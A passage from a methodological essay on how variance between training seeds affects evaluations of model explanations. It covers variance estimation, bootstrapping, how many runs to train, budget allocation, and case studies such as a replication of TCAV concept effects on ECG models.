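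If the team also scores every explanation K times, it can estimate all four variances. Reveron-Fonseca uses the standard formulas, which are based on mean squares (MS), the variances in an analysis of variance:

$$\hat\sigma_e^2 = MS_e \qquad \hat\sigma_{ab}^2 = \frac{MS_{ab} - MS_e}{K}$$

$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{MS_a - MS_{ab}}{nK} \qquad \hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{MS_b - MS_{ab}}{RK}$$

As in the original model, a stands for run effects, b for instance effects, ab for run-by-instance effects and e for scoring noise. Each formula subtracts the variation that the noisier terms would produce anyway.

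Reveron-Fonseca trained each type of agent with 30 seeds and replayed every trained agent three more times. Scoring noise made up 25 per cent of the between-seed variance in the gap between the agents' success rates, and 76 per cent of the between-seed variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent of the better type had learned the task. Replaying the agents changed that verdict for 8 of the 30. A verdict on whether an explanation is "faithful" could be similarly noisy if many scores lie near the threshold.

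### Resampling runs and instances together

Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for the choice of both runs and instances without estimating each variance separately. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data with replacement.

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of a mean score from a table with n rows, one for each instance, and R columns, one for each run. Each round draws n rows and R columns with replacement and averages the scores in the cells where they meet. With five runs, a round might draw columns 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, so run 1 counts twice and run 2 is left out. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the spread of these averages approximates the uncertainty of the original mean. If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuning runs, their scores are averaged for each seed before the bootstrap.

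To compare two methods, the procedure draws the same rows for both. It also draws the same columns if the runs are paired, for example because both methods start from the same pretrained models. Otherwise, it draws each method's columns separately. If the hypothesis is that the second method scores higher, the p-value is the share of rounds in which it scores lower.

Sellam and colleagues used the Multi-Bootstrap to study gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation, over 60 occupations, between a system's gender preferences and the actual employment statistics. To reduce the bias, they trained BERT on text with swapped pronouns, either by continuing the pretraining of existing models or by starting from scratch. With 25 models for each approach, the average correlations were 0.256 and 0.192:

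| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Only the runs | 0.005 |
| Only the occupations | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A team that considered only the variation between runs would have concluded that training from scratch reduced bias further. That conclusion would be reasonable for these 60 occupations, but the evidence is too weak to extend it to occupations in general.

The mathematical guarantee for the Multi-Bootstrap applies when there are many runs and many instances. With five runs, resampling underestimates the variance due to runs by a fifth on average, and the procedure doesn't widen the interval to account for the small number of runs, as a t interval does. For the five averages above, resampling the runs would give an interval of roughly ±0.024, while the t interval is ±0.038. The Multi-Bootstrap suits a collection like the 25 MultiBERTs better than a typical study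 with three to five runs.

### Are the differences between runs only test-set noise?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) argues that most differences in accuracy between runs are weak evidence of the models' quality. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Test accuracy differed by 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

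Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs were really better, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The runs also made nearly independent errors on different images. For example, 36.2 per cent of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the errors were fully independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

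Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. His estimator is algebraically the same as the formula for shared instances above, so the run effect on accuracy is tiny, and the spread in test-set accuracy comes almost entirely from run-by-instance effects.

For a two-class task, Jordan shows that the variance of test accuracy between runs is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. With an error rate of 4.6 per cent and 1,000 test articles, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 points. Accuracy across 200 runs would then typically span about 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 points across the 200 CamemBERT models. Test-set noise may therefore explain most of that range, which matters for the check on equivalent models because the less accurate half may not have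 been much worse.

Jordan found two exceptions. Fine-tuning the large version of BERT was unstable, and nearly all the variation in its accuracy was real. The estimated standard deviation of that real variation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The run effect was also larger when the test images differed in kind from the training images, at 0.257 points on sketches compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs of the same types of object.

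*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is another counterexample. It repeated one fine-tuning recipe for a language model with different seeds and tested every model on the same 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of the test. Independent errors cannot make runs vary more than the sampling error, so some runs must have been better than others on many questions at once.

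Jordan studied only accuracy, but his objection may also apply to some explanation scores, particularly averages over few instances. In Chanin's audit, the training seed mattered far less for sae-probes, which averages over many datasets, than for sparse probing, which uses only a few. Jordan's objection may explain this. If each run happened to suit some datasets better than others, those differences would average out over many datasets.

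Explanations probably also vary more between runs than accuracy does, because training pushes every run towards high accuracy but usually doesn't constrain how the model reaches its outputs. The MultiBERTs show how widely a property other than accuracy can vary. Before the training on swapped pronouns, accuracy on the pronoun task was 62.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, while the correlation that measured bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Extra fine-tuning runs showed that most of this variation came from pretraining. But all the models were tested on the same 60 occupations, so part of the range may still be the kind of noise Jordan describes.

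Many faithfulness scores also depend on texts with deleted words. These texts are unlike the training data, and Jordan found that training runs differ more on unfamiliar inputs. Sellam and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on sentences designed to mislead language models varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Even where Jordan's objection holds, it applies only to averages. His runs had almost the same accuracy but disagreed about particular images, and a person who receives an explanation of one decision does not benefit from the differences cancelling out over thousands of other cases.

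Any team with several runs can repeat Jordan's split. The team divides the instances into two halves, calculates each run's average on each half, and checks whether the runs that score high on one half also score high on the other. In the example with shared articles, the expected correlation between the halves is about 0.9, because most of the spread comes from the run effect. For Jordan's fully trained classifiers, the correlation is close to zero. But a correlation from five runs is very imprecise, so the variance formula is usually more useful for small studies.

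### How many runs are enough?

A few runs give only a rough estimate of the between-run standard deviation. If the run averages follow a normal distribution and have a sample standard deviation s, these are the 95 per cent intervals:

| Runs | True standard deviation of the run averages | Margin around the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | ±2.5s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | ±1.2s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | ±0.72s |
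| 25 | 0.78s to 1.4s | ±0.41s |
| 200 | 0.91s to 1.1s | ±0.14s |

In the example with new articles for each run, s is 0.031, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.089. Removing the noise from the choice of articles leaves a between-run standard deviation of 0.027, with an interval of about 0.012 to 0.087. Five runs are enough to show that training variation exists in this case, but not how large it is.

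The number of runs a team needs depends on the difference it wants to detect. For a paired comparison, Reveron-Fonseca uses

$$R = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where V is the variance of the difference between paired runs and δ is the true gap between the methods. The constants give a test at the 5 per cent level an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. His agents needed 3 seeds for a gap of 20 percentage points in success rate, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Detecting a gap of 10 points in the share of seeds that passed the noisy yes-or-no verdict would have taken 93. No fixed number of runs can therefore be right for every study.

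Reveron-Fonseca recommends a short pilot study to estimate the variances before choosing the number of runs. If the pilot is too short, the required number of runs remains very uncertain. That number is proportional to the variance, and the upper end of its 95 per cent interval is almost 150 times the lower end after three pilot runs and still about seven times after ten.

Teams that test many configurations can estimate the variation between runs more precisely by pooling the estimates from each configuration. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports on 16 configurations of small language models, one with five runs and the others with two each. Two runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, but combining all 16 configurations gave an estimate as precise as one from 20 runs of a single configuration. This assumes that every configuration has the same variance between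 runs and that the runs are independent. The paper notes that the configurations shared training data in the same order, so their errors may have been related.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) averages the standard deviation between ten pretraining runs over 21 stages of training. This smooths the estimate, but successive stages of one run resemble each other, so they provide much less information than 21 separate sets of runs would. A team could pool explanation scores across configurations or stages, provided it first checks that the spread between runs is similar across them.

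## Is a fixed budget better spent on more runs or on more explained instances?

An extra training run makes an average score more precise by adding both a new model and new instances to explain. An extra instance adds no new model, but it usually uses far less of the budget. The best split depends on how much of the budget each one uses and on how much of the variance comes from training.

### What one instance costs

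For most automatic scores, the computing time for an instance depends on how many times the model processes a text. Comprehensiveness takes six passes, one for the full text and one for each of the five shortened versions. A saliency map adds a forward and a backward pass. If a pass takes a millisecond, which is plausible for short texts in large batches on a graphics processor (GPU), explaining and scoring an article takes about a hundredth of a second.

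Sampled Shapley values take far more computation. One common scheme puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time and records each change in the output. A text of 50 tokens takes about 50 passes for each order, so 200 orders take 10,000 passes, or 10 seconds. Filling in the missing features from a background set of 100 records can multiply the number of passes by 100. Sampling fewer orders saves time, but the team is then scoring noisier attributions, which rank the words less accurately and would probably have lower average comprehensiveness.

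Each call to a language model judge costs money. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports about 30 dollars in fees for the autointerp scores in its rescoring experiment, which covered four SAEs with five scoring seeds each. If 1,000 features were scored per SAE and seed, describing and testing each feature cost about 0.15 cents.

Human raters are the most expensive scorers. A rater who earns 20 dollars an hour and takes 15 minutes to read an article and judge its explanation costs 5 dollars per instance. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but a team may want to know both.

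Some metrics retrain the model, so their compute can't be meaningfully measured per instance. The best known is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. It removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model has seen incomplete inputs during training, so Hase and colleagues' objection to deleting words applies less here. But with five levels of removal and five seeds for each, ROAR needs 25 training runs to score one explanation method, or 50 GPU-hours if each run takes two. ROAR also can't show which features a deployed model uses, because it measures the accuracy of other models.

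Recursive ROAR, a later version for text by Madsen and colleagues, needs more computation because it computes new explanations after each round of removal. ROAD, a later metric by Rong and colleagues, needs less because it avoids retraining by filling in removed pixels with estimates based on their neighbours.

### The best split

Suppose a team trains R models and scores each on n new instances. Let B be the between-run variance and W the variance of the scores within a run, both estimated as in "How should variation between training runs be measured?". The average score then has the variance

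$$V = \frac{B}{R} + \frac{W}{Rn}$$

If a run costs T and an instance costs E, the total cost is

$$C = R\,(T + nE)$$

Solving the second equation for R and substituting it into the first gives

$$V = \frac{1}{C}\left(BT + WE + nBE + \frac{WT}{n}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{T}{E}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}$$

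The budget C does not appear in this formula, so a team with more money should train more models and keep the number of instances per model the same. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in B and W on the best n. In both cases below, choosing twice or half the best n raises the standard error by only about 4 per cent, so rough estimates of B and W are good enough.

### Thirty GPU-hours

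Take the classifier from the previous section, with B = 0.00075 and W = 0.04. Suppose training takes two hours (7,200 seconds), explaining and scoring an article takes 10 seconds, and the team has 30 GPU-hours. The best number of instances per run is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{7200}{10}\cdot\frac{0.04}{0.00075}} \approx 196$$

Each run then takes 9,160 seconds in total, so the budget covers 11 runs, and the standard error is 0.009. If the team used the whole budget on one run, it could explain 10,080 articles, but the standard error would be 0.027.

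The team would not notice the larger error. It would calculate a standard error of 0.20/√10,080, or 0.002, from the spread of the 10,080 scores. That figure is correct for a claim about the one trained model but nearly 14 times too small for a claim about the training method.

The table shows other ways to use the 30 hours. The last column gives the approximate 95 per cent margin of error, which includes the uncertainty from estimating the spread between runs from only a few runs.

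| Runs | Instances per run | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,080 | 0.027 | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 4,680 | 0.019 | ±0.25 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 0.012 | ±0.035 |
| 8 | 630 | 0.010 | ±0.024 |
| 12 | 180 | 0.009 | ±0.020 |
| 14 | 51 | 0.010 | ±0.023 |

Twelve runs of 180 instances use the whole budget and do slightly better than 11 runs of 196, which leave two hours unused. Any number of runs from eight to 14 gives a similar result. Two runs have a smaller standard error than one, but they are too few to estimate the spread between runs well enough for a useful margin of error.

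### Nineteen hundred dollars for human raters

Now suppose people score the explanations at 5 dollars each, a training run costs 20 dollars, and the budget is 1,900 dollars. B and W stay the same. A run now costs only four times as much as an instance, so the best n falls to about 15. The team can afford 20 runs with 15 ratings each, which gives a standard error of 0.013. One run with 376 ratings would give a standard error of 0.029.

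By this calculation, even when ratings are expensive, it is better to spread them over many models and collect only a few for each than to collect as many as possible for one model. Most of the budget still goes to the raters, and training takes about a fifth, compared with about four fifths in the first case. A team that finds 20 runs inconvenient can train ten and collect 34 ratings for each, which gives a standard error of 0.014, only a small loss of precision.

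This plan works only if each run gets new articles. Reveron-Fonseca gives the variance of an average score when every run uses the same instances and scores each of them K times:

$$V = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{ab}^2}{Rn} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RnK} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}$$

The last term comes from the choice of instances. It applies to claims about instances in general, and training more models does not reduce it. In the previous section's example, differences between articles made up about 0.03 of W. If the raters judged the same 15 articles for all 20 models, the standard error would be 0.046, which is larger than the standard error for a single run with 376 ratings. If each run uses new articles, this term is divided by Rn as well.

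Scoring an explanation a second time reduces only the formula's term for scoring noise, while adding a new instance also reduces the terms for the instances. If both use the same amount of the budget, adding an instance is better.

The same reasoning applies to ROAR, with retraining seeds in place of instances. All 25 retrained models learn from data altered using one original model's explanations, so the extra seeds do not measure how the result would change if another original model had produced the explanations. If the explanations take little computation, each original model requires one training run and each retraining seed requires five, one for each level of removal. A second retraining seed is then worthwhile only if the variance between retraining seeds is more than ten times the variance between original models. Otherwise it is better to retrain once at each level and repeat the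 whole procedure with new original models.

### When one run is enough, or all there is

If the budget covers only one training run, there is no choice to make between more runs and more explained instances. *Pythia* (2023) introduced language models in eight sizes, with one training run for each model. Its developers considered repeating the runs but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. Researchers who explain such a model can spend their whole budget on instances, provided that they limit their claims to that model.

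The formula also applies only when the team wants an average. A bank that owes each applicant an explanation has to explain every decision its deployed model makes. A researcher who wants to know how much the explanation of one text varies has to explain that text under many models, as in the CamemBERT study, which used 100 models and two news passages. Explaining new instances in each run would not help the bank or the researcher.

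Finally, B may be so small that a second run is not worth doing. In the 30-hour case, one run is better than two only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.0008. In the example it is 0.027, more than 30 times as large. For the human ratings, the threshold is about 0.0015. Jordan's results for accuracy show that run effects can be very small, but a team cannot tell from a single run whether this is true of its own scores. It needs a pilot study or published results for a similar model and metric.

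Even the best split of a fixed budget may not allow enough runs to answer a question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds would support a claimed improvement from reinforcement learning, which trains language models further by rewarding good outputs. Each configuration needs 16 seeds for an improvement of 5 percentage points and about a hundred for an improvement of 2 points. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. *What Broke & Why* warns against using the spread between prompts in this calculation, which would be the same mistake as using W in place of B. A team limited to five runs would do better to make a narrower claim than to look for a 2-point difference.

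### Paying for the hyperparameter search

Tuning uses part of the same budget. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) examines how to divide computing between trying new settings and repeating the chosen ones. It recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise and argues that extra seeds cannot make up for too small a search. Rankings of algorithms on continuous-control tasks still depended on the size of the search after performance began to level off.

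In the first case above, tuning with 25 trials of two hours each would take 50 GPU-hours, more than the whole budget. The team could tune on shorter runs or reuse published settings. If it tunes once for all its runs, the search takes a fixed amount of compute, which reduces the number of runs but leaves the best n unchanged. If it repeats a 25-trial search for every run, each run and its search take 26 times as much compute as the run alone, and the best n is about five times as large, before allowing for any increase in B. Sharing one search takes far less compute, and Bouthillier and colleagues accept it as a compromise.

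These results are about task performance, and the settings with the best accuracy may not give the most faithful explanations. A team that wants to make a general claim about explanations may therefore have to score several good settings, not just the best one.

### Where the SAEBench audit spent its compute

Chanin's audit of SAEBench shows that scoring can take much more GPU time than training. All its experiments ran on H100 GPUs. Each of the 12 Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours to train, and each of the four SAEs with larger differences took about 12, for a total of 84 H100-hours. Chanin then ran six evaluations on every snapshot of every SAE, which took another 500 to 650 hours.

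Scoring each of the 244 snapshots took 2 to 2.7 hours, almost as long as training a Matryoshka SAE. Sparse probing, TPP, SCR and RAVEL each took 20 to 40 minutes. The sae-probes test took 5 to 15 minutes once the language model's activations were stored, and it was the most reliable of the quality metrics.

The Matryoshka experiment, with three seeds for each variant and 11 snapshots for each run, took about 350 H100-hours. If Chanin had scored only the finished SAEs, the same compute would have been enough for about 65 runs, or 16 seeds for each variant. The snapshots were useful because they showed that some metrics get worse as training improves the SAE. But more seeds would often have been better for deciding which variant is best.

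The allocation formula, applied to snapshots instead of instances, gives a rough idea of when it is worth scoring more than one snapshot per run. For sparse probing with k = 1, the seed accounted for 71 per cent of the variance and the snapshot for 24 per cent, so the best number of snapshots per run is below one, which in practice means scoring each run once. For TPP top-100, where the seed accounted for 8 per cent and the snapshot for 89 per cent, the best number is about four. These results are approximate because the formula treats snapshots as independent draws, whereas much of their variation may be a steady trend.

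Chanin used only one seed for each of the four quite different SAEs because their training took too long to repeat. Two more seeds for each SAE would have added 96 hours of training, and scoring the eight new SAEs once at the end would have added about 20 hours. Scoring all 28 snapshots of each would have taken more than 450 hours, which is most of the time the extra seeds would have needed. The audit could have had three seeds per design for about a fifth more time than it spent on snapshot evaluations.

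### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Teams that can't repeat pretraining can often repeat fine-tuning. Sellam and colleagues estimate that pretraining one BERT model took 1,728 TPU-hours, while training five pronoun-resolution systems on top of it took 20 GPU-hours. TPU-hours and GPU-hours are not equivalent, but the difference is still very large.

This saving makes the estimate less precise when the claim also covers pretraining. If P is the variance from the pretraining seed and F is the variance from the fine-tuning seed, the average score over 25 fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model has a variance of P + F/25, apart from the noise due to instances. In the gender-bias experiment, P was larger than F, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed most of the variation.

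If several pretrained models are already available, the team can start each fine-tuning run from a different one. With 25 of them, the variance falls to (P + F)/25 for the same amount of fine-tuning. When P and F are equal, that is 13 times lower. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model more than once still helps separate F from P, but it estimates the overall average poorly.

### Public collections of repeated runs

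Several groups have published models that differ only in their training seeds, which removes the largest cost for anyone who can use them:

| Collection | Models | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 |
| PolyPythias | Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 of each size |
| Mistral | GPT-2 small and medium | 5 of each size |
| Chanin's SAEs | Four Matryoshka variants for Gemma 2 2B | 3 of each variant |

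The second of these comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine runs to the existing one at each of the five sizes. The seeds control the initial weights and the order of the data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) combines PolyPythias and the GPT-2 models with six runs of another 160-million-parameter model, Parc-Pythia, so researchers can also check a result across collections.

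When the models are free to download, T covers only any fine-tuning, so the best n is smaller. If the team explains the downloaded models as they are, T is almost zero and, by the formula, it is best to use every available run before adding instances. Scoring each run still takes compute. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) used only five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size because of limited compute. Its test text was only 4,662 tokens long, but the paper also followed each run through many stages of training.

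Leaving out runs is risky when a few of them behave unusually. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with lower accuracy. A team that picked three of those ten at random would have a 47 per cent chance of missing both, and would then underestimate how much the training method's results can vary.

None of the 40 runs at the smaller sizes was an outlier by the same test, which limits how far results from public collections apply to larger models. However, Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of how models represent grammar and meaning developed similarly at every size, with average correlations of at least 0.94. But they did not study explanations, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. They note that ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model exist, but the group that trained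 them has not released them.

### Checkpoints of one run

Many projects save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training. Scoring ten checkpoints from one run avoids the compute of training ten models, but the checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their training history, so averaging over them leaves the run effect in place.

In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. From about step 10,000 of 143,000 until the end of training, models with different seeds agreed with a kappa of about 0.5, while each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers. Estimating B from the last few checkpoints of one run would therefore probably give a number that is far too small.

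Earlier checkpoints can cause the opposite error, because the model is still improving and that trend adds to the spread. There is also no fixed ratio for converting snapshot variance into seed variance. For the two SAEBench metrics above, the snapshot variance was about a third of the seed variance for one and 11 times as large for the other.

Checkpoints are still useful for reducing the noise within a run. If a score fluctuates near the end of training, averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints gives a steadier value and requires no additional training, only more scoring. The team can then treat this average as one observation and compare it with the averages from other runs.

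## What can a single run show when two models are compared?

Suppose a team downloads two text classifiers, A and B, and scores their explanations on the same 400 articles. A's average comprehensiveness is 0.05 higher, and the article-by-article differences have a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard error is 0.24/√400 = 0.012, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.026 to 0.074. The team has good evidence that A's explanations score higher than B's on articles of this kind, even though each classifier comes from a single training run. The comparison does not show whether A's training method gives more faithful explanations than B's, and scoring more articles would not change that.

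### Which claims need more than one run

| Claim | Is one run enough? | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| This released model's explanations have a mean score of 0.4 | Yes | Enough instances, and repeated scoring if the scorer is random |
| Model A's explanations score higher than model B's | Yes | The same instances for both, with error bars |
| This training method can produce a model with unfaithful explanations | Yes | One clear case |
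| It is false that accurate models always have faithful explanations | Yes | One counterexample |
| Method A gives more faithful explanations than method B | No | Several runs of each, or a reliable outside estimate of the between-run variance |
| Variant 3 is the best of these five | No | Several runs of each, and an allowance for the number of comparisons |
| The task depends on this feature | No | Many runs, and a test that does not rely on one type of model |

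A single run can show that a result is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often that result occurs. If a training method produced unfaithful explanations in only 5 per cent of runs, a team's first run would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing them.

A single run gives the least support to claims about the task itself. A team that had trained only the CamemBERT classifier whose explanations emphasized punctuation might conclude that telling news from opinion depends on punctuation. Even if every run used punctuation, that would show only that the training method tends to produce models that use it. Retraining without the feature, as in ROAR, is a better test of whether the task depends on it.

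Sometimes a team has many runs of one method and only one of another. Sellam and colleagues treat the single model as a fixed baseline, so they compare a training method with one particular model. For example, the original BERT did better than all 25 MultiBERTs at recognizing duplicate questions and worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. These gaps could come from chance in the original run or from small differences in the training setup, and the 25 new runs cannot show which.

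### Borrowing a variance

A team with one run per method can still compare the methods if it knows the between-run variance from elsewhere. In the earlier example with five fine-tuning runs, this variance was 0.00075, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.027. If both methods have that variance, the difference between two single runs has a variance of 2 × 0.00075 = 0.0015. The smallest difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level is

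$$1.96 \times \sqrt{0.0015} \approx 0.076$$

The difference of 0.05 between A and B is below the threshold, so it doesn't show that the methods differ. Including the sampling error from the 400 articles raises the threshold slightly, to 0.08.

An observed gap below the threshold does not show that the methods are equal either. If the true gap were 0.076, two single runs would miss the threshold half the time. The true gap would have to be about 0.11 to be detected 80 per cent of the time. Adding runs of just one method helps a little. With five runs of A and one of B, the threshold falls from 0.076 to 0.059, but it stays above 0.053 however many runs of A are added.

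The calculation treats 0.027 as known, but it is an estimate from five runs, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.012 to 0.087. The correct threshold could therefore be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.24. Borrowing an estimate is reasonably safe when it comes from many runs, or when the observed difference would exceed even the threshold calculated from the upper end of the interval.

The borrowed runs should also use the same score, a similar model and similar data, and neither new method should be less stable than the one that produced the borrowed runs. In Jordan's experiments, an accuracy threshold borrowed from the smaller version of BERT would have been ten times too low for the large one.

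Finally, the borrowed runs must vary every factor that counts as chance in the new claim. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses single runs throughout because training runs are expensive, but it gives a reference value for the noise. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model 90 per cent of the way through training and finished it three times with different data. The average benchmark scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The three models shared their initial weights and nine tenths of their training, so this figure leaves out most of what a new seed would change. It is therefore a lower limit on the noise, and a threshold based on it would be too low by an unknown amount.

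Comparing several variants raises the threshold further. If five equally good variants each have one run, the best and worst will differ by more than 0.076 about 29 per cent of the time. A threshold that allows for comparing the best and worst of the five would be about 0.106. This helps explain why close variants, such as those in Chanin's audit of SAEBench, are hard to rank.

### How often a single comparison misleads

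Bouthillier and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion from a single run of each method. They took the standard deviation σ of a result from their five tasks and declared method A better if its result beat B's by about 2σ, the typical size of published improvements on those tasks. When the methods were equally good, they wrongly declared A better about 10 per cent of the time. When A was better by a meaningful amount, they failed to detect it about 75 per cent of the time.

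Both rates follow roughly from the rule. The difference between two single results has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so chance alone exceeds 2σ about 8 per cent of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues count an improvement as meaningful if A would beat B in at least three out of four pairs of runs. For normally distributed results, that requires a true gap of only 0.95σ, less than half the threshold, so the difference in most single comparisons will fall below 2σ.

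More runs do not help if the threshold stays the same. With averages over 50 runs, false positives fell below 5 per cent, but the rule missed about 90 per cent of meaningful improvements. Averaging removes most of the noise, so a true gap of 1σ almost never produces a measured gap of 2σ. The threshold has to shrink as the number of runs grows, as it does in an ordinary t test.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend a test based on P(A > B), the probability that a run of A scores higher than a run of B. The team trains both methods k times in pairs, ideally with the same data split and seeds within each pair, and calculates the share of pairs that A wins:

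$$\hat{P}(A > B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{A_i > B_i\}$$

The team then resamples the pairs with replacement to get a confidence interval. It concludes that A is better only if the lower end is above 0.5, because otherwise chance could explain the result, and the upper end is above 0.75, because otherwise the improvement is too small to matter. In the simulations, this test had about 5 per cent false positives and 30 per cent false negatives, and it worked nearly as well when all runs shared one hyperparameter search.

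The value of 0.75 is a convention that Bouthillier and colleagues chose because it separated noise from published improvements on their tasks. They say each research community should set its own. For our example scores, 0.75 corresponds to a true gap of about 0.026. With a true gap that size, two single runs would show a gap above the 0.076 threshold only about 10 per cent of the time.

To find the number of runs, they use a formula that sets both error rates at 5 per cent:

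$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(0.75 - 0.5)}\right)^2 \approx 28.9$$

This gives 29 runs of each method. Accepting a 20 per cent chance of missing a real improvement reduces the number to 17. Detecting a probability of 0.6 at the original error rates would take 181. The formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. A sign test, which counts wins only within matched pairs, uses less of the information and would need roughly 40 pairs for the same error rates.

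The test is unreliable with very few pairs. If A wins all three pairs, it also wins all three in every resample, so the interval is the single point 1 and A counts as better. If the two methods were equally good, A would still win all three pairs one time in eight. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which compares object detectors over four paired seeds, points out a similar limit. Even if one method wins all four pairs, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Six is the smallest number of pairs that can reach significance at the 5 per cent level, and only if one method wins all six.

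### Concept effects that reversed after retraining

A result can be highly significant in one trained model and reverse in the next. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. They examined how its output related to three clinical concepts: irregular timing between heartbeats, abnormal (ectopic) beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm.

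The researchers used Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to look for each concept inside the network. They took up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without, and trained a linear classifier to separate them using the network's activations at a given depth. The classifier gives a direction that represents the concept. They calculated the share of test windows for which moving the activations in that direction raised the model's confidence in atrial fibrillation, and compared it with the share for directions learned from randomly labelled windows. They repeated all this 200 times with new samples of windows.

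Irregular beats are more common during atrial fibrillation, so a concept direction might simply reproduce the diagnosis. To guard against this, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt every direction using only windows without atrial fibrillation. In the original model, eight of the nine combinations of concept and depth were then significant at p < 0.001. They trained four more networks with new initial weights and data orders and repeated the analysis. A plus sign means that the concept raised the model's confidence more often than a random direction did, and a minus sign means less often:

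| Concept | Depth | Original model | Models with + | Models with − | Not significant | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversed |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversed |
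| Ectopic beats | Final | + | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversed |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | Not significant | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicated |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | − | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversed |

Jennah and colleagues count three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals. But by their rule, an effect replicates only if it is significant in all five models, and one of the three, the effect of distance at the middle depth, was not significant in the original. That rule gives two replications and three inconclusive results. In each of the four reversals, at least two of the retrained networks contradicted the original, so the reversals do not depend on one unusual model.

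The small p-values could not show whether the result would reverse in other runs, because all 200 repetitions used the same trained model. They measure how much the result depends on the choice of windows, and more repetitions would make them smaller without adding information about other runs. The repetitions also overlapped because they drew on the same pool of windows, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence even for a single model. Some of the reversals may be between weak effects.

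The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, and it appeared in a minor journal. Jennah and colleagues say that five models can show that reversals occur but not how common they are. Five models cannot establish stability either, because an effect that is positive in 80 per cent of runs has a 33 per cent chance of being positive in all five. But the study is enough to refute the general claim that a concept effect must be stable if it is significant in one model and survives a check for confounding.

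### When training noise exceeds the effects

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a project to fine-tune language models to reason in Greek. The team spent weeks comparing training data and recipes, usually with one run of each. Late in the project, it checked these comparisons by retraining one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 36 billion parameters, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions.

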